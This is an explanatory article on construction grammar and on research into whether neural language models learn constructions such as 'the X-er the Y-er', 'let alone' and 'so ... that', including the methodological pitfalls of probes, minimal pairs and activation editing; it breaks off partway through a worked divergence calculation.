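# Construction grammar and what neural language models learn about idiosyncratic constructions

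## What construction grammar says

Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories according to which knowing a language means knowing a large stock of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a meaning or function. On this view, words, idioms and the patterns speakers use to build whole sentences are all constructions. Charles Fillmore, Paul Kay and their colleagues at Berkeley developed the approach in the 1980s, starting from idioms and other awkward cases, and Adele Goldberg extended it to the most basic sentence types in the 1990s. Since about 2020, researchers have used it to examine neural language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words.

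Weissweiler and colleagues (2023), in *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*, give the example "The more papers we write, the more fun we have". Someone who knew every word and ordinary rule of English would still have trouble with this sentence. "The" normally opens a phrase built around a noun, but in this pattern it must come before a comparative such as "more" or "bigger". The object of "write" comes before "we" instead of after the verb. No "and" or "if" joins the two halves, and Goldberg (2003) notes in *Constructions* that neither half is easy to classify as a noun phrase or a clause. English speakers also understand that the amount of fun depends on the number of papers, although no word means "in proportion as".

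*Regularity and Idiomaticity in Grammatical Constructions* (1988) traces the "the" in this pattern, which linguists call the comparative correlative or "the X-er the Y-er", to an Old English demonstrative that also survives in "so much the better". Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor also discuss a reviewer's suggestion that the pattern belongs with sayings like "Garbage in, garbage out". They reply that such resemblances help only the hearer. A foreigner might well guess what the sentence means, but could not have known in advance that English speakers say it that way. They call such an expression an encoding idiom, and other examples are "wide awake" and "answer the door". With "kick the bucket", the hearer cannot safely guess the meaning either.

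By contrast, a phrase like "red ball" is compositional: its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and the general way they are combined. Anyone who knows "red", "ball" and how English adjectives modify nouns can work it out without learning the phrase separately. Speakers can also work out the meaning of a new "the more..., the more..." sentence, but they need a rule that serves only that pattern.

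### From single words to open patterns

Goldberg turned this contrast into a definition in her 1995 book. In the version reproduced by the hellog blog post *構文文法における構文とは?* (2018), C is a construction if and only if it is a pair ⟨F, S⟩ of a form F and a meaning S, where some aspect of F or S is "not strictly predictable" from C's parts or from constructions already established. "The X-er the Y-er" qualifies because both its form and its meaning have unpredictable aspects, while "red ball" does not qualify because its form and meaning are predictable.

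By 2003 Goldberg was reporting that many researchers also wanted to count some predictable patterns as constructions, provided that people use them often enough to store them. Her 2006 book added these patterns to the 1995 definition. "I don't know" is a good candidate because its grammar and meaning are entirely ordinary, but English speakers say it so often that they plausibly remember it whole. A linguist can apply the 1995 test just by analysing a sentence, whereas the 2006 version requires usage counts and some evidence about memory. The 2006 version also doesn't specify how frequent an expression must be, so the boundary between a stored construction and a phrase assembled on the spot becomes a matter of degree.

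Under either version, a construction can be any size. The examples below, most of them from Goldberg's lists, range from a single word to a pattern with no fixed words.

| Kind of construction | Example | Fixed part | Open part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | avocado | the whole word | none |
| Part-filled word | anti-war | anti- | the noun |
| Filled idiom | give the devil his due | all the words, apart from the verb's ending | none |
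| Part-filled idiom | jog someone's memory | "jog" and "memory" | whose memory it is |
| Mostly open pattern | the X-er the Y-er | "the", twice, and the comparative form | everything else |
| Fully open pattern | He baked her a muffin | no word, only the grammatical roles | subject, verb and both objects |

Each position, or slot, in a construction is either fixed to one word or open to a class of words. A construction with only fixed words is substantive, and one with only open slots is schematic. Most constructions fall between the two. Fillmore and colleagues observed that the steps along this scale can be very small, though they used the term "formal" where later linguists tend to use "schematic". Nothing can change in "It takes one to know one". In "trip the light fantastic", the verb's ending can change, and in "blow one's nose", the possessive can vary too. A fixed saying can also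 be an instance of an open pattern, as "The bigger they come, the harder they fall" is of "the X-er the Y-er".

An ordinary sentence combines several constructions at once. Goldberg (2003) gave the example "What did Liza buy the child?" Besides the six words, it contains the double-object pattern (also found in "He baked her a muffin"), a question pattern, the inversion of subject and auxiliary verb, and the patterns for verb phrases and noun phrases. Speakers can combine constructions freely as long as their requirements do not clash. "Liza sent storage a book" sounds wrong because the double-object pattern needs a recipient who can receive something, and storage cannot. Construction grammarians use this free combination to explain how people produce endless new sentences from a finite stock of constructions.

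### The case of "let alone"

Any theory of grammar can accommodate a list of exceptions, but the 1988 article by Fillmore and colleagues shows that the supposed exceptions follow grammatical rules of their own. Its main example is "let alone", as in "He doesn't like shrimp, let alone squid".

The article gives such sentences the form F ⟨X A Y let alone B⟩. In "I doubt he made colonel in World War II, let alone general", F is "I doubt", X is "he made", Y is "in World War II", and the contrasting items A and B are "colonel" and "general". Like "and", "let alone" joins two items of the same grammatical type, but sentences that allow "and" or "but" do not always allow "let alone". English speakers accept "Shrimp and squid Moishe won't eat" but reject "Shrimp let alone squid Moishe won't eat". They also accept "Max won't eat shrimp but Minnie will" and reject "Max won't eat shrimp let alone Minnie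 will".

The contrast can involve several pairs, as in "He wouldn't lend a friend a bicycle, let alone a stranger a car". A speaker can also separate the pairs and repeat "let alone" for each, as in "He wouldn't lend a friend, let alone a stranger, a bicycle, let alone a car". The three linguists found only one other English construction that allows this, "not ... but ...".

The meaning of "let alone" depends on a scale, which the article's appendix defines mathematically. Suppose we rank four linguists from most to least learned, and four languages from easiest to hardest. Each pair d of a linguist and a language yields a proposition P(d), "this linguist can read this language". A pair d is lower than a pair e if d comes no later than e in either ranking and earlier in at least one. The propositions form a scalar model when P(e) entails P(d) exactly when d is lower than e. So if the third-best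 linguist can read Greek, the second-best can read French. Negation reverses the entailment: a linguist who cannot read French cannot read Greek. "Let alone" requires the stronger claim to come first, so "She can't read French, let alone Greek" is fine and "She can't read Greek, let alone French" is odd, at least for anyone who ranks the languages this way.

There is also a rule about when to use "let alone". Someone asks whether the kids got their breakfast on time, and the parent replies, "I barely got up in time to eat lunch, let alone cook breakfast". The part after "let alone" answers the question. The part before it makes a stronger claim than the question required, which makes the answer more emphatic. In the philosopher Paul Grice's terms, the speaker can be both relevant and informative in one sentence, even when the most relevant statement isn't the most informative one.

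The three linguists at first believed that "let alone" needed a negative word or something close to one, but then they found real utterances like "You've got enough material there for a whole semester, let alone a week". They suggested that the speaker is denying a doubt someone else has just raised, and that this denial meets the requirement for a negative. *An afterthought on let alone*, a later re-examination, adds a use in which the first clause is the relevant one and the second is an afterthought. These corrections leave the main finding in place and, if anything, show how much there is to know about the phrase.

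The 1988 article uses "let alone" to make a general argument about grammar. Speakers cannot have memorised every "let alone" sentence, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited. They also cannot derive them from the general rules of English, which don't predict the scale, the order of the claims or the odd restrictions on placement. The grammar must therefore contain some rules that tie a whole pattern directly to a meaning and a use. A device powerful enough to describe "let alone" can also describe adjective plus noun, as a very simple case with no special conditions, so there seems to be little reason to keep separate machinery for the "core" of a language and its "periphery".

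That last step is an appeal to economy, and Fillmore and colleagues make it cautiously, writing that "it can be hoped" that a single type of machinery will cover both the core and the periphery. The facts about "let alone" show that the periphery has rules, but the core could still have additional machinery.

Goldberg extended the argument to learning. Linguists of every school accept that children have to learn the odd patterns from what they hear. The regular patterns are more frequent and more uniform, so they ought to be easier to learn the same way, and she sees no reason to assume that children need inborn help with them.

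### Who sneezed the foam off the cappuccino?

Goldberg makes the bolder claim that even the most common sentence types, not just unusual ones like those above, are constructions with meanings of their own. She calls them argument structure constructions because speakers use them to express who did what to whom. The best-known evidence is the sentence "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino", which Goldberg credits to Kathleen Ahrens in *The Relationships Between Verbs and Constructions* (1998).

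1. "Sneeze" needs only a sneezer. "She sneezed" is a complete sentence, and the verb does not normally take an object.
2. In the cappuccino sentence the verb has an object, "the foam", and a path, "off her cappuccino". The sentence means that she made the foam move by sneezing.
3. None of the words means "cause to move". "Off" gives a direction, but it does the same in "The foam is off the cappuccino", where nobody moves anything.
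4. Many other sentences with a subject, a verb, an object and a path phrase also describe someone making something move, for instance "Pat put the ball on the table".
5. So the pattern itself contributes the meaning "X causes Y to move along path Z", and the verb here names the means.

Goldberg calls this pattern the caused-motion construction. The reasoning works by elimination, so it depends on the claim that the meaning does not come from the words, especially the verb. An opponent can argue that English has a second verb "sneeze", meaning "to move something by sneezing".

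Goldberg finds such a verb implausible. She knows of no language with a separate stem for that meaning, and verbs would soon need many extra senses. Goldberg (2013), in *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical Rules or Derivational Verb Templates*, counts seven patterns for "cough" alone, among them "coughed the milk out of her nose", "coughed herself hoarse" and "coughed her way to the emergency room". Writers also freely invent new cases. In one of her examples, townspeople were unable to "pray Mrs. Smith's two little boys home again".

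The prefix "re-" provides further evidence, because it attaches to verbs that express causation by themselves. People can refill a tub, but "She resneezed the foam off the cappuccino" sounds bad. If "sneeze" had come to mean causing motion, the prefix should fit. Apparently the verb still just means "sneeze", even in a sentence about moving foam.

Nonsense verbs offer a more direct test because they have no stored meaning. When experimenters asked people what "moop" means in "She mooped him something", 60 percent answered "give", and the rest gave other meanings involving some sort of transfer, such as "tell". In a later experiment, Johnson and Goldberg showed people sentences like "He daxed her the norp" and asked them to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a real word. After that sentence, people recognized "give" and "handed" faster than "put". They were also somewhat faster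 with "transfer", which rarely occurs in the double-object pattern, so the effect does not come only from remembering which verbs usually occur in that pattern. Researchers have since tried similar sentences on language models.

Müller and Wechsler (2014), in *Lexical Approaches to Argument Structure*, defend the opposing, lexical view. They propose a lexical rule, which is a general rule of grammar that takes a verb like "sneeze" and yields a derived verb that needs an object and a path. Speakers don't have to store the derived verb, just as they don't have to store every regular past tense. Its meaning can also be broken into parts. For "Mary kicked Joe the ball", their rule gives cause(kick(x, y), receive(z, y)), which includes the ordinary meaning of "kick" as one component. They argue that the constructionist ends up with exactly the same composite meaning.

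They also deny that constructions make for a simpler grammar, because verbs with similar meanings can differ in the constructions they allow. "She told him the story" is fine but "She explained him the story" is odd, and Goldberg agrees that any theory has to record such facts verb by verb.

By this point the two sides are fairly close. In 2013 Goldberg distinguished older lexical rules, which swap one verb for another, from newer "templates", which add an invisible affix to a verb but leave the verb itself intact. She grants that the newer kind escapes most of her objections and calls it a close cousin of her own theory. Müller and Wechsler concede that sentences of the "sneeze" type, taken alone, give no rational grounds for choosing between the two accounts. The cappuccino sentence does show that English speakers know a piece of meaning, "cause to move", that is separate from the verb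 "sneeze" and available to many verbs. Each side has looked elsewhere for evidence on whether that meaning belongs to a sentence pattern or to a rule about verbs.

Goldberg uses idioms to argue against the view that a verb determines everything that follows it. In "She laughed her way across town", speakers cannot replace "her way" with "her path" or "a way". If the verb did determine all of this, there would have to be a derived verb "laugh" that requires a possessive, the specific noun "way" and a phrase describing a path. She argues that languages do not generally have verbs with such specific requirements. "Look on the bright side" and "eat someone out of house and home" would need even stranger verbs.

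Müller and Wechsler point to sentences such as "She then offered and made me a wonderful espresso". Verbs that share their objects like this generally need the same number and kind of dependents. "Offer" has three participants and "make" normally has two, so "make" must have gained its third before it joined "offer", and therefore before any sentence pattern could supply one. This is a strong argument against constructions that exist only as whole phrases. One of their reviewers noted that a constructionist could let the double-object pattern attach to "made" first. Müller and Wechsler reply that the construction is then effectively a lexical rule.

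### The generative alternative

Construction grammar's main rival is mainstream generative grammar, the research programme that Noam Chomsky began in 1957. Generative grammarians study sentence form largely apart from meaning and use, and look for a small set of very general rules. By the 1980s Chomsky regarded constructions as by-products of those rules. On this view, "passive" is only a convenient label for sentences like "The armadillo was hit by a car", which result from general principles about where noun phrases can appear in many kinds of sentence. Generative grammarians treat idioms and oddities as peripheral to a core grammar. They argue that this core is too complex for children to learn from what they hear using general intelligence alone, so part of it must be innate.

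Fillmore made something like the construction of traditional school grammar the basic unit of explanation, instead of abstract principles. Van Trijp (2025) calls this "a grammarian's gambit" in *A Modern Synthesis*.

The camps overlap more than this suggests. Fillmore and colleagues placed their article within the broad generative tradition and kept its requirement for explicit rules. Müller and Wechsler, who reject Goldberg's account of verbs, accept meaningful phrasal constructions for "student after student" and "Off with his head!" Almost everyone agrees that some patterns carry a meaning of their own and that people have to learn them. They disagree about the regular patterns, such as passives, questions and double objects, and about what a learner must already have in order to learn them.

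Evidence about learning could separate the two positions. If regular patterns are by-products of general principles, a learner who has the principles should get all the patterns that follow from them, and the frequency of each pattern should matter little. If speakers learn each pattern from examples, their command of it should depend on how often it occurs and how closely it resembles patterns they already know. The claim about innateness can also be tested. A learner that started without grammatical rules and picked up both the regular and the odd patterns from examples would undercut the argument that the core is unlearnable, though it would not show that children learn the same way.

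Neural language models come close to being learners of that kind, since their builders write no grammar into them. Yet researchers mostly tested them with tests from generative linguistics. A typical one checks whether a model prefers "is" to "are" in "The teacher who met the students is smart". Weissweiler and colleagues complained in 2023 that the debate over whether models are a guide to human language relied mainly on such tests.

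## What counts as a model knowing a construction

Tests like the choice between "is" and "are" work because a language model gives a probability to every word that might fill a position. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Autoregressive models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, predict each token from the ones before it. Masked models, of which Google's BERT (2018) is the best known, predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The division into tokens is based on frequency, not word structure. For example, "uninteresting" becomes "un", "int", "ere" and "sting" (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, *Construction Grammar and Language Models*, 2024).

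To score a whole sentence with an autoregressive model, researchers add up the logarithms of its token probabilities:

log P(sentence) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, so a less expected sentence has a higher surprisal. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Masked models don't read from left to right, so researchers hide each token in turn, note the probability the model gives it, and add the logarithms. The sum, called a "pseudo-log-likelihood", isn't the sentence's true log probability, but researchers use it in the same way to compare sentences.

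### Five things a model might know

"Knowing" a construction can mean at least five things. The table uses "the X-er the Y-er" to illustrate them.

| Ability | What a model with this ability would do |
|---|---|
| Telling instances from look-alikes | Separate "The older the wine, the better the taste" from "The older man drank the better wine" |
| Respecting the fixed words | Expect "the" after "The more we write," and give "a" a low probability there |
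| Respecting the open slots | Allow "the longer" or "the more tedious", but not "the long" |
| Drawing the right meaning | Work out from "The older the wine, the better the taste" that the older of two wines tastes better |
| Extending the pattern to new words | Accept "The glippier the wine, the better the taste" after meeting the invented adjective "glippy" elsewhere |

Some methods target one of these abilities. For example, affinity measures test knowledge of fixed and open slots, inference tests assess knowledge of meaning, and controlled rearing tests extension to unfamiliar cases.

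A model could easily have some of these abilities and lack others. It might learn that "the" tends to follow "The more we write" just because such strings are common, without learning that one amount depends on the other. It might accept "the longer" and "the better" because both are common, but reject "the glippier". Weissweiler and colleagues' *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* gives a reason to expect models to learn a construction's form better than its meaning. A model needs the structure of a construction to predict a hidden word in it, but may not need the meaning, so training might do little to teach the meaning.

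They also cite a 2022 experiment, by some of the same researchers, that showed this gap. A simple classifier could use the activations of BERT and two related models to distinguish "the X-er the Y-er" sentences from close imitations, but none of the models did better than chance when they had to apply the construction's meaning. Those models are old, and newer results are more mixed. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that models learn the meaning of patterns like "let alone", while *CxMP* (2026), which covers nine constructions, found that open models with 70 billion parameters still did poorly on some of them.

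### How the evidence can mislead

Researchers have four main ways to look for these abilities, and each can go wrong in both directions.

**Minimal pairs.** The probability of a single sentence is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical, because it also depends on how likely anyone is to express that message. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why it helps to compare two sentences with the same message. Suppose a speaker chooses a message m with probability P(m) and makes a mistake in wording it with a small probability ε. If K different mistakes are possible, the correct sentence has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and the sentence with one particular mistake has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε)ε/K. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε, so the comparison depends only on the mistake.

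The cancellation fails if the two sentences suggest different messages. The 2019 model GPT-2 gave the correct "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. A model can therefore fail the test even if it knows the agreement rule. It can also pass a test without knowing the relevant rule. In a case adapted from another of Hu and colleagues' examples, a model with no knowledge of reflexive pronouns might still prefer "He went to the store himself" to "Cordelia went to the store himself", because "he" is a more common subject than "Cordelia".

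Some critics say that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that knows the grammar should give any grammatical sentence a higher probability than any ungrammatical one. Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, neither model scored above 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. But the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80 percent of minimal pairs. This is the expected result if a sentence's probability depends heavily on its message, which varies a lot between unrelated sentences.

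**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, off a model's internal activations. A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, not because the model encodes the property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang propose also training the probe on a task with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it provides very little evidence about the model.

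A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover sentence structure from 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, then tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs. Probe accuracy did not predict how well a model did on the pairs. They also checked whether a probe had found the link that a pair depended on, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success in finding the link matched the model's success on the pair only 40 to 60 percent of the time.

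Probes produce false negatives too. They usually read one layer, or one vector that summarises a sentence. The information may be elsewhere in the model, or in a form that a simple classifier can't decode.

Researchers can also prompt the model with a direct question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that the answers were generally worse than judgments taken from the models' probabilities. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Hu and colleagues imagine a model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It could know English as well as any other model and still be unable to answer "Is this sentence grammatical?" *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes the same point about smaller models, whose knowledge can go undetected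 when a test also demands other skills.

A model can also answer correctly without knowing the construction. The sentence about sneezing foam off a cappuccino has appeared in linguistics texts since the 1990s, and a model trained on those texts may repeat their analysis without being able to apply it to a new sentence.

In activation editing, researchers run a model on two sentences, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the prediction changes. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) applied this method to seven constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual place, such as questions with "what" and relative clauses. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) summarises the result as evidence of a representation in Pythia-6.9B that all seven share.

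Edits have an advantage over probes because they change what the model does, but they can also produce effects that don't occur in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit may work by activating an otherwise dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a related problem with methods that learn which part of the state to copy. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying a single learned direction shifted the prediction about a movie review three times as far as copying the entire state, which contains that direction. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it no longer rewarded larger effects.

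False negatives arise when researchers delete a component and the rest of the network compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that deleting one attention layer caused another to contribute more, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation, though it was imperfect and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components are already active in the intact model, so "repair" may be the wrong word. Either way, a component can be important even if deleting it changes little.

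### CxGBERT

*CxGBERT* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of constructions in BERT. To get a large number of sentences labelled by construction, the researchers used a list of constructions from an algorithm that the linguist Jonathan Dunn published in 2017. The algorithm searches a corpus for recurring sequences of words, parts of speech and broad meaning classes, and keeps those whose members are strongly associated. The list contained over 22,000 patterns. One was a personal pronoun + "didn't" + verb + "how", as in "She didn't understand how I could do so poorly". The researchers then looked for the patterns in about 4.6 million sentences from Wikipedia.

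BERT had to decide whether two sentences contained the same pattern, so guessing would give 50 percent. In most versions of the test, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, which means that they continued its training on examples of the task. These are the results for all 21,681 patterns in the test:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT without any training on the task | 60% |
| BERT with its weights frozen and a new classifier on top | 69% |
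| BERT fine-tuned on 100 examples | 64% |
| BERT fine-tuned on 500 examples | 86% |
| BERT fine-tuned on the full training set | 93% |
| A simpler network with one fixed vector per word, full training set | 62% |

With 500 examples, there were more than forty times as many patterns as examples, so BERT can't have learned the patterns one by one during fine-tuning. It must have learned a general way to detect that two sentences share a pattern, probably by drawing on what it had already learned from ordinary text. The simpler network's low score suggests that similar vocabulary was not enough to solve the task.

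The researchers think the gap between the frozen and fine-tuned versions shows that the information is inside BERT's layers but not in its output. If so, the frozen test gave a false negative. Fine-tuning could also have created part of the ability, and the figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. They also somewhat overstate typical performance, because each is the best of five runs, and with less training data fewer runs came close to the best.

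It is also unclear how many of the patterns are constructions. After 500 examples, BERT reached 89 percent on patterns found in 2 to 50 sentences, but 55 percent on those found in more than 10,000. The very common patterns included a preposition followed by "his". The researchers doubted that a construction grammarian would accept such patterns as constructions, since they have no clear meaning of their own. Many of the rarer patterns were short. Weissweiler and colleagues object that no linguist had checked the list, which makes it hard to draw general conclusions from the scores.

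The study lacked a control with arbitrary groupings. The researchers could have sorted the same sentences by a feature unrelated to constructions, such as having a preposition as the fifth word, and given BERT 500 examples of that grouping. If BERT had reached 86 percent again, the original score would only mean that it quickly learns to match patterns of any kind. Without this control, the study supports only the claim that, after a little fine-tuning, BERT can tell that two sentences share a pattern, usually a short one. This is close to telling instances from look-alikes. The task did not require BERT to interpret a pattern or extend it to new words.

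BERT's original training includes judging whether one sentence follows another in a document. In a second experiment, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues trained a new BERT from scratch on "documents" made of sentences that share a pattern, and compared it with one trained on the same sentences in their original articles. For patterns with up to 10,000 instances, the two did about equally well on most later tasks. On a test of sentence similarity, they scored 79.8 and 80.9, while a version trained on shuffled sentences scored only 28.2. The researchers concluded that ordinary text already gives BERT the information that grouping by pattern supplies. But the two models might have learned different information, because knowing which sentences share a topic might be about as useful for these tasks as knowing which share a pattern.

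### Constructions that no speaker has

In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) tested what happens when the constructions are wrong. They collected 100 sentences for each of five clause types, including passives and double-object sentences. As far as linguists can tell, all the sentences in a set share one clause-level construction, so any further division should be spurious.

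Dunn and Eida began by prompting GPT-4 with invented names, such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction", because real names might have been in its training data. Each prompt gave one example and six sentences, all from the same set, and asked for the three that were instances of the construction. GPT-4 nearly always chose three, and very rarely answered that none of the sentences matched. Dunn and Eida report that it sorted the sentences consistently more than 90 percent of the time, regardless of the name or the example.

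That number is hard to interpret because most pairs of sentences had little opportunity to be sorted inconsistently, and the paper gives no figure for random sorting. With 100 prompts for each name and set, any two of the 100 sentences appeared together only about 0.3 times on average. The experiment is more convincing as a warning about prompts, since GPT-4 usually found a construction when asked to look for one that doesn't exist.

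In the other experiment, Dunn and Eida averaged Pythia-1.4B's activations over each sentence to get a sentence embedding. A simple classifier trained on these embeddings told the five real clause types apart with scores between 0.88 and 0.93 out of 1. They then used a clustering algorithm to split each set of 100 sentences into two groups, and trained the same kind of classifier to tell the groups apart. It scored between 0.94 and 0.99, better than for the real constructions. (In one version the passives formed a single cluster, so there was nothing to classify.) When they read the sentences, they could see no grammatical difference between the groups. For example, "You can change the color of a control" was in one group and "You change the layout by moving the fields to predefined drop areas" was in the other.

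Dunn and Eida's conclusion that the model has "hallucinated" constructions goes too far, because their procedure is circular. The clustering algorithm assigned each embedding to the nearer of two centres, which draws a flat boundary between the clusters. The classifier, a logistic regression, then fitted a flat boundary to the same embeddings. It was almost certain to separate the clusters, and points with no linguistic content would have given much the same result.

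They are still right to warn that a probe's accuracy can't show that a construction exists, because a probe can separate two groups of sentences very accurately even if no speaker would recognise the distinction. CxGBERT avoids the circularity, because its labels came from a corpus and not from BERT's own embeddings. But BERT's score couldn't show whether the items on Dunn's list were constructions or just recurring sequences. Dunn and Eida acknowledge that minimal pairs are safer in this respect, although researchers can only write them for constructions they already know about.

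### What standard syntax tests leave out

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by using the established tests for syntax, which have clearer standards of evidence. Weissweiler and colleagues argue, however, that these tests fit many constructions badly.

Many syntax probes test whether a model represents dependency trees, in which each word except one depends on another word, its head. In "red ball", for example, "red" depends on "ball". But some constructions have no head. In "thirty miles an hour", neither "thirty miles" nor "an hour" depends on the other. Others combine several parts. "The X-er the Y-er" needs two instances of "the", two comparatives and two clauses, and a model could represent every link between pairs of words correctly without representing the whole pattern. Weissweiler and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out what such a representation would look like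 in a model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another.

Another common method compares the activations for the same word in two constructions. A difference suggests that the model is sensitive to the construction, but doesn't show whether it represents where the construction begins and ends, or what can go in each slot. Minimal pairs require two sentences that differ in only one respect, which is easy with "is" and "are", but many constructions have no counterpart that similar.

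The early work on constructions avoided these limits by inventing new tests, but this made the results harder to compare. Weissweiler and colleagues found four studies, each based on a different view of what a model should know. CxGBERT tested whether a model can tell if two sentences share a construction. The others tested whether sentences cluster by pattern or by verb, whether open slots are harder to predict than fixed words, and whether a model can recognise and apply "the X-er the Y-er". Weissweiler and colleagues thought it was difficult to draw any conclusion from more than one study at a time.

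Constructions are still a small part of research on syntax in language models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on the subject that appeared up to July 2025. English was the only language in 69 percent of them, and 58 percent of the results came from BERT and its variants. Most research dealt with formal matters such as sentence structure, agreement and parts of speech. The review groups constructions with argument structure, passives, the dative alternation and relative clauses, and models were less accurate than average in this category.

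The review also found that 81 percent of the work only observed models, without intervening in them to find out what causes their behaviour. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent reported finding the syntactic information they were looking for. This rate varied little between phenomena, whereas behavioural tests showed clear differences in how well models handle them. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe does not reliably measure how good a model's syntactic representations are, or whether the model uses them.

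## Recognising a construction by its form

"It was so big that it fell over", "I was so happy that I was freed" and "I was so certain that I saw you" all consist of a subject, a verb, "so", an adjective and a "that" clause, but they differ in what causes what. Two research teams, both including Leonie Weissweiler, used such sentences to test whether language models can distinguish constructions with almost the same surface form, and reached opposite conclusions.

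| Type | Example | What the "that" clause gives | Without "so" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result sentence | It was so big that it fell over | the result of being so big | ungrammatical |
| Reason sentence | I was so happy that I was freed | the reason for the happiness | fine |
| Content sentence | I was so certain that I saw you | what the speaker was certain of | fine |

Linguists call the pattern in result sentences such as "It was so big that it fell over" the causal excess construction. "Big" can't take a "that" clause by itself, so the clause depends on "so", or more exactly on the whole construction. "Happy" and "certain" can take a "that" clause themselves, which is why a speaker can drop "so" before them or replace it with "very".

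The adjective doesn't always determine the type of sentence. "I was so happy that I cried" is a result sentence, although "happy" also occurs in reason sentences. A speaker can even use a reason clause and a result clause together, as in "I was so happy that I was freed that I cried".

### The evidence that models fail

For *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) collected 323 sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews. These included 111 pairs that use the same adjective, once in a result sentence and once in a reason or content sentence. For example, "he became so frustrated that he left the room" gives a result, and "I am so frustrated that a $500 purchase brought such short lived joy" gives a reason. The other 101 were result sentences with adjectives like "abrupt", which work like "big".

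In the main test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether a sentence still follows when "so" is removed. "I was so happy that I was freed" implies "I was happy that I was freed". But "I was so happy that I cried" does not imply "I was happy that I cried", which means the speaker was glad about crying. The models were right about 90 percent of the time on reason and content sentences but less than 10 percent of the time on result sentences, evidently because they answered "yes" to almost everything.

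Zhou and colleagues then tried simpler questions. When they asked whether the two parts of a sentence were causally related, Llama 2 found a causal relation in over 90 percent of sentences of every type, including content sentences, which have none. GPT-4 was right on 59 percent of the result sentences from the pairs, 41 percent of the reason sentences and 15 percent of the content sentences. When it had to choose which part was the cause, where guessing would give 50 percent, it was right on 55 percent of the paired result sentences and 79 percent of the reason sentences.

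Another prompt put "not" before "so" and asked whether the event had happened, as in "He was not so big that he fell. Did he fall?" GPT-4 scored 2 percent on the paired result sentences. The grading may be too harsh. The answer key has "no", but the prompt also offered "uncertain", and a careful reader might choose that because the man could have fallen for another reason.

The models showed some sensitivity to the grammar. When asked to label sentences as good or bad, they rejected 36 to 40 percent of ungrammatical sentences like "It was big that it fell over", but only 15 to 24 percent of grammatical ones like "I was happy that I cried".

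The researchers also trained probes on the activations of Llama 2 and on sentence vectors from OpenAI's ada-002 embedding model. No adjective appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising adjectives. They describe the probes as only slightly better than a classifier that saw each sentence's words without their order. They concluded that the models do not adequately represent the meaning of these constructions, and that GPT-4 was not significantly better than GPT-3.5 at any of the tasks.

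### Hiding one word at a time

Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, objected that answering a prompt also requires other skills, such as following instructions and reasoning about grammar. They therefore hid words in the sentences and examined the probabilities that RoBERTa, a masked model from 2019, gave to the words that might fill the gap, without asking it questions or training a classifier. RoBERTa is weaker than the models in the earlier study, so a success would be harder to attribute to size.

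One of their two measures is a word's *global affinity*, the probability that the model gives the word when it is hidden and the rest of the sentence is visible. If RoBERTa is given "It was ___ big that it fell over" and assigns "so" a probability of 0.95, the global affinity of "so" is 0.95. A high value means that the context largely determines the word.

*Local affinity* measures how much the prediction at one position depends on one other word. The researchers hide the word at the first position and record the probabilities of all possible fillers, which form a distribution P. Then they hide the other word as well and record the new distribution Q at the same position. The local affinity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, which compares each with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

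JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over all possible words. The result is 0 if hiding the other word changes nothing and 1 bit if the two distributions have no word in common.

As an invented example, suppose that only "day" and "lunch" could fill the gap in "She practised day after ___". With the earlier "day" visible, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With it hidden, the model gives each 0.5. The average is (0.7, 0.3), and the calculation is:

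- for P, 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168
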